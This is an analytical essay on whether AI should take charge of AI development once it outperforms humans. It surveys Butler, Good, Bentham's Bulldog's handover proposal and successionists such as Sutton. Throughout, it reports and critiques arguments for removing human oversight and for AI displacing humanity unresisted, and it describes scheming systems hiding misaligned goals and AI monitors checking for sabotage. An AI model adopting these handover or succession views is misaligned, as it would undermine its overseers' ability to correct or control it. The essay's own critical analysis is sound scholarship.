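# Should AI Be Put in Charge of AI Development Once It Outperforms Humans?

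## The argument and the terms it uses

AI development is all the work of making new artificial intelligence systems: research, engineering, training, testing, safety assessment and the decision to deploy. People used to do nearly all of it. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies, which expect to build systems that can make their own successors. Should people put AI systems in charge of AI development once those systems are better at it than people are?

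The case for doing so can rest on a short argument:

1. AI will come to outperform people at every intellectual task.
2. Developing AI is an intellectual task, and so is overseeing its development.
3. Whoever is best at a task should have charge of it.
4. So, once AI outperforms people, AI should have charge of AI development.
5. Human oversight of AI development then becomes pointless, because the overseers judge the work less well than the system that does it.

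In this report, an AI system is in charge if it can make decisions that no human has to approve or can readily reverse. A system that drafts every plan for a person to sign is not in charge if the person can refuse. Human oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does, judge it, and stop or correct it. The handover is the transfer of AI development from people to AI systems, which other writers call "handoff", "deference" or "passing the buck".

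These claims differ in kind. The claim that AI will outperform people at everything is a prediction, and evidence can bear on it. The claim that the best performer should be in charge is a principle about who ought to decide, and no measurement of an AI system could establish it. Someone could therefore accept every forecast about ability and still reject the conclusion. The claim that oversight is pointless doesn't follow from the others without the further assumption that a check by a less able party adds nothing. Few people believe that in general, since a proofreader, for example, can be useful without writing better than the novelist.

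The word "best" is also difficult to apply, because being best at a task requires a standard for doing it well. Programmers mostly agree on what counts as good code, but they agree much less on when a company should release a risky system, because the answer depends on how much danger people will accept and on whose behalf. An AI might predict the consequences of a release better than anyone without resolving that disagreement.

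Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made parts of this argument on separate occasions. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me". He had gone further earlier that month, in a Forbes interview summarised in *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026). He said he ultimately wanted to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI system, because a company trying to build AI that can run companies should not exempt itself. By August he was telling an interviewer that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). These statements are compatible, at least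 in principle. A chief executive answers to a board, so an AI could manage OpenAI from day to day without being in charge, as long as human directors could overrule or dismiss it. It is less clear whether they would manage to dismiss an executive far more able than themselves.

### Butler, Turing and Good

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He asked what creature would follow man "in the supremacy of the earth" and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He had steam engines and watches in mind, and his tone was playful. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by their usefulness to man as animals and plants are shaped by natural selection. He thought the self-regulating mechanisms that engineers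 kept adding would become for machines "what intellect has been to the human race".

Butler expected people to live comfortably under machine rule, much as horses and dogs live under human rule, because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build the next generation. That last task, he wrote, would "remain always in our hands". His comfortable future therefore depends on people controlling machine development, and a handover would end that control. Butler partly saw this problem, since he allowed that machines might eventually acquire reproductive organs of their own. He closed by demanding war to the death against every machine, and added that if such a war was already impossible, human servitude had already begun.

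Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, gave reasons to expect the same outcome from thinking machines. He said they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so they would soon surpass human powers. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he said, and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. Turing predicted this outcome but did not argue in the talk that machines would deserve control.

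The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument most of its present form. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) observed that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and would then hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. He wrote that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He added, "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings".

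Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

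Writers who quote the passage almost always leave out that proviso, according to Gizmodo. Without it, Good seems to be telling human inventors that they can stop work. But the proviso makes human control a condition of the benefit, so he cannot be cited in support of the view that oversight becomes pointless. He did want the machine built, and his paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on building one early. The proviso is puzzling, though, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would have to be able to trust its advice before they could control it.

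### Superintelligence, recursive self-improvement, alignment

Good's ultraintelligent machine is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at practically all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term standard with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of the book for Scientific American, the neuroscientist Christof Koch explains that Bostrom had several forms in mind. A system might have a better quality of mind, as Einstein had compared with most people, or consist of many Einsteins working as a team, or be fast enough to reach general relativity in an hour instead of a decade. The numbered argument can start from something weaker than any of these, because an AI can outperform people without far exceeding them.

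Recursive self-improvement is the process Good described, in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which is also better at design and so builds a still more capable one. Whether this ends in an explosion depends on how the gain in ability compares with the growing difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose the first generation takes a year to build and every later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time for $n$ generations is then $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{2^{n-1}}$ years, which stays below two however large $n$ is. If every generation takes a full year, there is still recursive self-improvement but no explosion. Real development would run into limits that are not included in this sum, such as the supply of computer chips and the time experiments take.

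Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern system rather than writing those goals into it line by line. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers by small amounts until its behaviour scores well, but a system can score well while pursuing something its developers did not intend. Greater ability does not solve this problem. In an example of Bostrom's that Koch retells, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make people happy might achieve it extremely well by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

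A system might also hide misaligned goals to pass tests and gain influence, which researchers call scheming. The Apollo Research report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) argues that these companies still have no clear method for training systems that reliably pursue intended goals, and that it is increasingly hard to tell a misaligned system from an aligned one by testing. If the report is right, a company could learn that a system is better than its staff at every measurable part of the work and still not know what the system would do if put in charge of that work.

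### What "should" can mean

In Turing's phrase "we should have to expect", "should" is an older usage meaning "would". The word is ambiguous in the claim that "AI should have charge of AI development", which could be a forecast, advice to human beings, or an impartial moral judgement.

Read as a forecast, like "the train should be here by noon", the claim is that AI will end up running its own development whatever anyone thinks of the idea. Butler made this kind of forecast when he called the outcome "simply a question of time". The forecast rests on a causal claim rather than on the principle that the best performer should be in charge. It assumes that companies and countries that keep people making the decisions will fall behind those that don't, and that nobody can hold the latter back. AI need not be better than humans at every task for this to happen, since a system that is merely faster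 and cheaper at most of the work might win such a race. But a forecast gives nobody a reason to approve of the outcome or hasten it, and if competition eliminates human oversight, it does not follow that the oversight was useless.

The prudential reading, which treats the conclusion as advice to human beings, requires more. On this reading, AI should be in charge because people will be better off, like Butler's domesticated humans under the machines' "beneficent rule". The principle about the best performer then has to mean that people fare better when the ablest party decides, which is true only if that party uses its ability on their behalf. So the prudential reading depends on alignment as well as the whole argument. It also depends on the strongest form of the prediction about ability, because the AI must excel at knowing what is good for people as well as at engineering. Good's two safeguards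 are relevant to this reading. They are the aim of serving human beings and a machine that stays under control if that aim turns out wrong.

The impartial judgement counts everyone's interests, including those of the machines if they have any. Butler touched on it when he imagined machines without jealousy or avarice, embodying "all that the best and wisest man can ever dare to aim at". By this judgement, the handover could be good even if humans did badly out of it, provided that enough good came of it elsewhere. Alignment with developers' intentions is therefore no longer essential, but the case for the handover now depends on the AI's aims being better than ours, or its existence being more valuable. These claims are harder to show, and neither follows from the AI being better at intellectual tasks. Successionists, who think an AI takeover would be good or at least that people should not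 resist it, defend claims of this sort.

Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings. For example, "It is coming anyway, so we may as well welcome it" moves from a forecast to a recommendation with no argument connecting them. Butler kept the two separate. He thought machine supremacy was certain, predicted that people would probably be better off under it, and credited the machines with a better character than ours, but he still called for their destruction.

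### The parts of AI development

In the numbered argument, AI development is a single task that someone either is or isn't in charge of. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into three parts. Execution is doing the work, such as writing the code for an experiment. Review is checking the work. For example, an AI monitor might read other AI systems' logs and flag signs of sabotage. Decision-making is setting directions and authorising steps, such as the public release of a new model.

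A company can hand over execution and keep decision-making. Pistillo and colleagues describe a project at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which AI systems designed every experiment and setting the direction was the only meaningful role left to a human. The systems' skill at experiments did not give them authority over the project's purpose. People have to grant that authority separately, so the report counts a handover as complete only when AI systems have both the capability and the authority to do all three parts without human involvement. Mistakes in decision-making can also be harder to undo than mistakes in execution. A programmer can usually undo faulty code, but a company may be unable to recall a dangerous model after releasing it. So even someone who accepts that the best performer should do the work has a reason to treat the power to authorise it differently.

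Still, handing over execution creates pressure to hand over the rest. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole can run. Suppose human decisions and checks take up a fifth of a project's time, and AI reduces the time for everything else to almost nothing. The project can then run at most five times as fast. If the company halves the time humans take, the limit rises to ten times, and each further cut raises it more. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to make these cuts. This claim about incentives supports the forecast much better than it supports either of the other meanings of "should".

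The division between execution and decision-making is harder to maintain when AI systems also review the work. If only AI systems have checked it, the person who authorises the next step depends on which findings AI systems report, and may have little real control. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing human approval by slipping deliberately flawed proposals in among those that AI systems submit, and counting how many the humans reject. If a company's managers approved nearly all the flawed proposals, they would be making decisions in name only. Execution also involves many small decisions, such as which result to follow up or which oddity to ignore, and enough of them can fix a project's direction before anyone reaches the formal decision.

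People hold four main positions on the argument. Some would hand decisions to AI because they think it will decide better than people can, and that people will benefit. Successionists welcome AI as humanity's successor, whether or not humans benefit. A more cautious group would hand over AI development in stages, as evidence grows that AI is capable and trustworthy, with humans keeping the final say. Others would keep humans in charge even of systems that outperform them, because they doubt that such systems can be trusted or deny that ability gives a right to decide.

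## The case for handing decisions to AI because it will decide better

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) is the fullest recent defence of the principle that whoever is best at a task should have charge of it. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, made the case in June 2026 as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He makes two claims, and someone could accept either without the other. The first is that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions in place of people. The second is that these should be AIs that think hard about morality and change their values when they find good reason to.

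He would hand over more than AI development, and much of the essay is about the distant future and the resources of space. But he expects AI systems to become so complex that people will struggle to make good decisions about managing them, and such decisions are a large part of AI development.

### Virtue, intellect and speed

He puts virtue first. Evolution shaped people without regard to morality, whereas developers build AI systems with moral directives in mind, so he sees no comparable limit on how honest or compassionate an AI could be. He thinks current AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people. He writes that Claude isn't coherent enough to be president, but that if it were, he would generally expect to prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

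The numbered argument mentions only ability, so the AIs' virtue is an additional reason to hand over decisions. It is also the reason with the weakest evidence, since a scheming system would act friendly too. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this, and says nobody should hand over decisions until they are reasonably confident that developers have solved alignment. The AIs must therefore be virtuous before they take over, and the friendly behavior of current models doesn't establish that they will be.

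The argument from intellectual ability is closer to the original principle that AI should take charge once it outperforms humans. Superintelligence will bring problems that people may be unable to solve, such as how to divide the resources of space without rivals wasting them in competition, or how to stop small groups from using future technology to destroy civilisations. Some of these problems have answers that don't depend on morality, and a more intelligent decision-maker should get more of them right.

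His remaining argument is that some threats may call for decisions faster than any person can make them. This is less persuasive for AI development than for defence against an attack, because the pace of AI development is largely what would leave human decision-makers behind. Whoever controls AI development might be able to slow it down instead of handing it over to AI. Slowing down would require rivals to cooperate, which they may not do. But Bentham's Bulldog isn't opposed to delay. In *For A Deep Reflection*, he argues that people should reflect before they transform the cosmos, and that AI labour could make the period of reflection short.

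### Why the AIs should be able to change their minds

Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be a disaster to build AIs that preserve present human values, because those values are probably wrong in important ways. Nearly every past society practised some form of oppression that its members took for granted, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. His main example is wild animals, which make up almost all sentient beings but which most people have never considered. He fears that people will neglect digital minds in the same way, and on a far larger scale. AIs that preserved our values would preserve these errors too, as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed their morality on everyone after them.

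He expects that unless someone fixes values in place, they will drift towards whatever spreads most efficiently, which may not be good. He therefore wants AIs to steer this change by careful moral reasoning. This is a strong argument against freezing values but a weaker one for AI control, because people have also changed their minds about past oppression. He grants that human decision-making has improved dramatically, but doubts it will improve enough before the future is settled.

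To show how much is at stake, he compares three futures. In an optimal world, decision-makers pursue the correct moral values. In a compromise world, they pursue a bargain among reasonable moral views. In an unguided world, nobody aims at either, and competing interests shape the future much as they shape the present. He guesses that a handover done well leads to the optimal world if objective moral truths exist and to the compromise world if they don't, and that human control leads to the unguided world. He also guesses that the compromise world has less than 10% of the value of the optimal one, and that the unguided world has less than 10% of the value of the compromise world, and therefore less than 1% of the value of the optimal one.

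He doesn't derive these figures, but he gives reasons to expect large gaps, some of them from population ethics. Under totalism, a population is better the more total welfare it has, so the best world might contain an enormous number of barely happy lives. Under critical-level theories, an extra life is good only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, so that same world might be worse than an empty one. A civilisation that chose the wrong theory could lose nearly everything that is valuable under the right one. For the compromise world, he imagines a parliament of theories, with seats in proportion to the views people would hold after ideal reflection, such as 50% totalists and 20% critical-level theorists.

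Ratios like these can justify almost any gamble. If the unguided world is worth 1 and the optimal world 100, a handover with a 2% chance of the optimal world and a 98% chance of a worthless one has an expected value of 2, twice that of human control. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a bet, and he has good reasons not to. A misaligned AI could produce something much worse than a worthless world, and he asks whether to hand over, not when, so people can wait for better odds. Still, given these guesses, waiting looks like a large risk to anyone who fears that the chance will pass.

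The comparison also assumes that people who keep control will leave the future unguided, but they could ask AIs to work out a good compromise and then carry it out themselves. Such a compromise may be hard for anyone to work out. A reader whose reply appears with the essay on Forethought's site doubted that enough data about people's values exists for even a superintelligence to do it. The reader had voted for Brexit and was tired of hearing wrong explanations of why.

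### Six preconditions

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most critical decisions only to AIs that meet six conditions:

- **Alignment.** There is strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. It could come from consistently good behaviour when they have a real chance to misbehave, or from interpretability, the study of a system's internal workings.
- **Philosophical aptitude.** The AIs care about finding moral truths and sometimes reach views that people don't hold. Professional philosophers could judge whether they are better at philosophy than the best humans.
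- **No lock-in.** They remain willing to revise their values in response to new evidence.
- **Coherence.** Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- **Intelligence.** They are able enough for the decisions they are given, and immensely superior to people before they take most of them.
- **Testing.** They have done well with lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and people have spent a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them.

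His conclusion is therefore conditional. When a reader asked how anyone could know that AI is capable of moral reasoning, he replied that people should hand over decisions if they have guarantees that it is. Many opponents of a handover could agree with that, because they doubt that such guarantees will ever exist. He allows an exception to the alignment condition when the alternative is worse. That exception could apply so often that the condition has little effect, since he guesses that the alternative is very bad, and a company in a race could easily persuade itself that its rivals make it even worse.

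He himself says that current AIs fail the coherence condition. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues more broadly that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. It distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). A model that has only moral performance might do well in familiar cases but badly in new ones, and it would face many new ones after a handover.

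Alignment is also in tension with openness to new values. Another reader asked why an AI aligned with human values would adopt a morality different from ours. The best answer is that its developers could intend it to follow the true morality, whatever that turns out to be. Anthropic's published principles for Claude express a similar hope that Claude will be "a good agent according to this true ethics", if there is one, and Bentham's Bulldog approves of the wording. An AI could then depart from our values and still be aligned, but one that has discovered a strange moral truth may look exactly like one whose values have gone wrong. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) treats moral divergence between people and a superintelligence as inevitable. It suggests that an AI ethics people can't understand would be a significant sign that superintelligence had arrived, but such an ethics might equally be a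 sign that training had failed.

Someone also has to apply the conditions at a definite moment. Bentham's Bulldog expects even a gradual handover to include such moments, because at some point people would have to give AIs control of the legal system. AI development has no obvious equivalent. A company can let AI systems design one more kind of experiment this month and approve one more kind of change the next, without ever having to ask whether all six conditions hold.

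### Moral truths that nobody can check

Philosophical aptitude is the hardest of the conditions to test because, while a programmer can run code to see whether it works, no experiment will show whether a moral view such as totalism is true. In the follow-up essay *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He rates current models above most undergraduates in philosophy but below doctoral students.

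His optimism rests partly on an analogy with people, who know many things they can't verify. He believes he knows, for example, that no leprechaun appeared in his bedroom two minutes ago, made a cup of soup and vanished. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and their ability to do philosophy was a by-product, so developers who set out to build good reasoners might do better. A reader denied the starting point and challenged him to name the most recently discovered moral truth and give evidence for it.

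One of his proposals is to have human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. The resulting AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. He concedes that this might never converge, because an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian could reason equally well. In a podcast discussion with him, Fin Moorhouse of Forethought doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. An error of taste in an early generation could pass to every later one, where people would be even less able to notice it.

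Bentham's Bulldog thinks a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman is arguably more promising. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for instance by giving different weight to intuition or simplicity. They would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the winner the moral questions. He admits that good reasoning may not be enough if morality also depends on starting with the right intuitions, which seems to me a serious gap in the plan.

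Two AI systems could forecast equally well but disagree about whether a vast population of barely happy lives would be very good or repellent, and we couldn't tell from their forecasting scores which was right. Agreement among many AIs would be better evidence if they were independent, but systems that learn from much the same human writing can share a mistake.

Forethought has also interviewed Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety. They discussed whether people must solve "metaphilosophy", roughly what makes philosophical reasoning succeed, before they can trust AIs with philosophical problems. Another topic was whether AI's wisdom will inevitably lag behind its ability in coding and mathematics. If it does, AI systems will look ready to run AI development, much of which is coding and mathematics, before they are fit to decide what that development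 should aim for.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI judges philosophical arguments, on the assumption that people can judge such arguments more easily than they can settle the questions themselves. The researchers rated 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory and other fields, and compared AI ratings with their own. More capable models generally did better, although step-by-step "thinking" typically didn't help. Even a strong model could make large errors. One argument in the collection claims to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so he ought to marry her. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The human raters gave this critique almost no credit, because the premise only reports a belief, but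 Claude Opus 4 scored its strength at 0.9 out of 1. Because one person supplied most of the human ratings used as the standard, the test can show AI approaching that person's judgement but not surpassing it.

Researchers also disagree about how well AI reasons morally in ordinary cases. *MoReBench* (2025) tested models on 1,000 moral scenarios against more than 23,000 human-written criteria. It found shortcomings that are hard to predict from a model's size or its scores on other reasoning tests, which is evidence against the view that moral skill comes with general ability. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) replies that the test was unfair, because the philosophers had listed relevant considerations while the models had written open-ended answers. When Zhu and Lazar had three leading models write lists too, the lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points,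 compared with scores of 68% to 72% for the open-ended answers. The models also raised many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

But LLaMA 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, covered 86%, a higher share than one of the leading models, so the ability to list considerations is probably not what makes a decision-maker wise. The small model's open-ended answers scored only 54%, and Zhu and Lazar agree that organising considerations into a sound judgement is a separate skill. They also cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%.

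Bentham's Bulldog could make a weaker claim, that AIs will get closer to the moral truth than people even if they never reach it. Nobody can measure how close they get, either. But even without a complete theory of ethics, people can recognise some moral mistakes, such as never having considered whether a group's suffering matters. An AI that pointed out such mistakes would be a valuable adviser even if it were not in charge.

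### The amateur's veto

People could stay in charge and have AI advise them. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this as a temporary arrangement, and notes that in chess a human working with an engine could for a time beat a stronger engine. He thinks the human eventually just gets in the way. Giving an amateur a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would not improve Carlsen's play. Likewise, if AI makes better decisions than people, it will usually be right when they disagree.

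This is a good argument against vetoing whatever looks odd. It doesn't show that people should have no veto, because an AI that is right more often than people can still occasionally be disastrously wrong, and a veto can be worth having if it prevents a rare disaster. Chess is different because the worst mistake only loses a game, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and nobody doubts that Carlsen wants to win. If the amateur suspected that Carlsen had bet against himself, the amateur would have a reason to keep the veto even if he was a much weaker player.

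*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that even when an AI is more accurate than human experts, people should treat its output as one reason among others, not as a replacement for their own judgement. This keeps people engaged, which helps them retain their expertise, and gives them grounds for oversight. However, the argument is about what to believe, and the output of a sufficiently reliable AI might still outweigh everything else a person knew. The argument therefore supports continued human judgement more clearly than a human veto.

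Bentham's Bulldog wants an early handover to be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. The chess analogy doesn't count against this, because the power to replace a player is different from the power to veto each move. But as long as people could readily replace the AI, it would not be fully in charge, so the early handover he proposes is closer to supervised delegation than his title suggests.

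His other objection to having AI only advise is that people would ignore advice they disliked. He says that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and that people would respond no better if an AI told them to take drastic action for wild animals. The errors that most need correcting are also likely to be the ones people most resist correcting, because they have already fixed the ones they didn't mind fixing.

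The evidence for this prediction is mixed. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reviews research in which people were reluctant to accept AI as a moral decision-maker, for example in self-driving cars that might have to choose whom to endanger. Yet *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that AI recommendations with reasons swayed people's moral judgements about as much as human social pressure did, while unexplained recommendations had less effect. That experiment used only 18 dilemmas, and changing an answer to a dilemma is much easier than giving up meat. Still, the results suggest that people would listen to an AI's moral arguments, even if they didn't always act on them.

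If people would reject the AI's moral advice, it is unclear why they would give it the power to act on that advice. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that each side in a moral dispute might agree to let AIs decide because each expects to be proved right. But some would turn out to be wrong, and they might then want to withdraw. He also proposes a deal in which people keep the solar system and AIs govern the rest of the universe. Taken literally, this would leave people in charge of AI development, since all the data centres are in the solar system. But the people who built the AIs would also be shaping the rulers of the rest of the universe.

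### Who would control the deciders

Few people have defended the whole proposal in print. One reader welcomed it as close to their own 2024 thesis, "ASI as Philosopher Kings". Another agreed that a handover to virtuous AIs could be good under ideal conditions, but objected that it is difficult to solve alignment and verify that the solution will hold forever. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), by an AI safety researcher, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested with much uncertainty that AIs might one day decide how to distribute resources to people. The post opposes the kind of future Bentham's Bulldog wants, though it isn't a reply to him. It compares such an AI to a benevolent dictator and argues that a model's good personality can never substitute for democratic process. On this view, a country does well because its institutions limit whoever holds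 power, and relying on finding a ruler who needs no limits would be a mistake.

The strongest of the readers' replies is that companies or states could capture the AIs. They can rewrite an AI's whole character, which nobody can do to a human official. They could build virtuous AIs, encourage the public to hand over power, and then alter the AIs to serve themselves. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AIs under such control wouldn't be virtuous, so his argument wouldn't favour them. The reader replied that an AI's virtue wouldn't prevent the alteration. Bentham's Bulldog proposes some protection in the essay, including an international project to build the AIs and a requirement that models from rival companies agree before they take power.

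These measures might make capture harder at the start, but the danger lasts as long as anyone can retrain the AIs. Removing the danger would mean taking that power away from people and letting the AIs control their own further development. If the AIs then turned out to be less virtuous than people had judged, people would have lost their best means of correcting them.

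## The case for AI as humanity's successor

Bentham's Bulldog would give AIs control because he expects them to govern well, and his proposed deal leaves people the solar system. Successionists would settle for less for humanity, and some would accept human extinction. Few of them rely on the principle that whoever is best at a task should be in charge of it. They appeal instead to kinship with AI, the history of the universe, the value of conscious experience or the well-being of future generations, and these reasons don't all support the same future.

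### AI as offspring

The view's most familiar image, AI as humanity's offspring, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, an essay hostile to the idea, quotes him as saying that human genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves" by creating AIs that will replace humanity. Moravec thought people should welcome this because "the children of our minds" would flourish.

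Parents expect to die before their children and don't usually think of this as a defeat. If AIs are humanity's children, their takeover might look like one more change of generations. But humanity also has human children, who would lose the world they would otherwise inherit. It is also unclear what would make an AI humanity's child. One possible answer is that it learned from human writing, but a system can do that without caring about anything the writers cared about.

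In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher makes the more modest claim that creating such beings could add meaning to our lives, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. That is a reason to create artificial offspring, but people could have them alongside human children and without giving them control of anything.

### Sutton's four steps

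Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-part argument for succession in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025):

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
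2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument and its conclusion, but disagreed with Sutton about how people should respond.

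The words "or augmented humans" make Sutton's conclusion much weaker than it first appears. If people with brain implants kept pace with their machines and approved every new AI system before anyone built it, his prediction would come true, but people would still be in charge of AI development. Someone who wants humans to keep control could therefore accept his whole argument and focus on augmentation.

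The argument's first step doesn't show that nobody can halt AI development. People can agree not to do one particular thing without agreeing on how to run the world, and governments that agreed on little else have signed arms-control treaties. Whether AI developers could reach a similar agreement is a practical question that the absence of a world government doesn't settle.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which isn't a reliable rule among people. The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs were probably cleverer than most of the politicians and generals who decided how to use them. Power also comes from office, wealth, inheritance and allies, and a clever person may have none of these. Sutton could reply that people differ very little in intelligence, whereas a superintelligence might exceed humans by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees, which have little control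 over what happens to their forests.

This reply is better, but humans' power over other animals doesn't come only from individual intelligence. Earlier in the interview, Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of how people in the Arctic learned to hunt seals. No hunter could have worked out all the steps alone, so each generation had to copy its elders and make small improvements. If human power depends mostly on accumulated knowledge and cooperation, an AI wouldn't gain power merely by being cleverer than any one person.

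AIs might be very good at accumulating knowledge. Sutton imagines an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn about different subjects and then absorbs what they bring back. But he warns that the returning information could contain viruses or hidden goals, and that you could "lose your mind this way". So an AI in charge of its own development would have a trust problem too, because it would need some way to tell whether a copy that knew more than it did still shared its aims.

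In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, made a different objection to associating intelligence with dominance. According to *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat's account of a conference session, he said there were "virtually zero instances" in the historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is hard to accept, since people have driven many species to extinction, though usually through hunting or farming and without intending to exterminate them. A superintelligence might also wipe out people without intending to, because it might need land and energy that they are using. Sutton agreed that the aim should be to avoid dominance, but his own fourth step predicts that the most intelligent will end up with the power.

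### From inevitable to good

Even if succession is inevitable, it might still be terrible. Sutton told Patel that both good and bad outcomes are possible. However, he has sometimes argued for accepting succession as well as predicting it. Truthdig quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist". If succession can't be prevented, resistance could only change when and how it happens, but resisting would still be worthwhile if some successions are much better than others.

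Sutton's reasons for welcoming the change are separate from the four steps. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves, so discovering how intelligence works would be a great success for science and the humanities. Another takes what he calls the point of view of the universe. He describes four great stages: dust, stars, life on the planets that stars make, and now designed entities. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People have children, for example, without knowing how a child's intelligence works. Designers who understand an intelligence can alter it deliberately, and designed AIs could go on to design others. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he says that people should embrace this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

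Coming later doesn't make a stage better. A universe that ended as thin, cold gas would also have reached a later stage, and that would be no reason for pride. Sutton's admiration for design does give a reason to prefer the latest stage, because design involves understanding, which is worth having. But developers understand little of what happens inside present AI systems, so these systems fit his description of design poorly. And if people handed over AI development before they understood intelligence, any understanding that followed might belong only to the AIs, leaving humanity without the self-knowledge that Sutton wants it to celebrate.

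Sutton said it is up to us whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. Patel answered that kinship wouldn't be enough, because Nazis were human too, and people would rightly worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He also worried about AIs gaining so much power so quickly when people don't fully understand them.

Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states. He thinks the present situation is "pretty bad", and that people who agree will be more open to change. Most people do have little power, but governments still depend on their populations for work, taxes and soldiers, and a dictator's rule ends when he dies, if not before. A superintelligence might not need people or die, so people could lose a good deal even if they have little influence now.

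Patel also thought that dissatisfaction was a poor reason to accept just any change. The Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, so a Russian who was tired of the tsar in the 1900s had reason to ask what would replace him. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned them against feeling entitled because they were here first. He said it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, because others will want something different, which will lead to conflict. He would rather people concentrated on their own lives and families.

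The same complaint applies to anyone who builds a successor. A company that creates a superintelligence imposes a particular future on others far more than a person who asks the company to wait. Sutton's modesty about controlling the future is therefore not a reason to prefer succession to restraint.

Patel then suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children. Such parents don't plan for a son to become president, but they try to raise someone who would behave decently as president. When Sutton asked whether there are values everyone can agree on, Patel said he didn't think so, but that people can still teach honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton didn't reject this, and added a principle he called very important, that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

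This principle is hard to reconcile with the four steps. If AIs will gain power because nobody can stop it, people who object will live under them anyway. Sutton could say that each step will be voluntary, since companies will choose to employ AI systems and individuals will choose implants. But a series of free choices can impose a result on people who made none of them, as when shoppers who drive to a supermarket put the village shop out of business. For the succession to be voluntary in a fuller sense, people would need some way to refuse it, and then it would no longer be inevitable.

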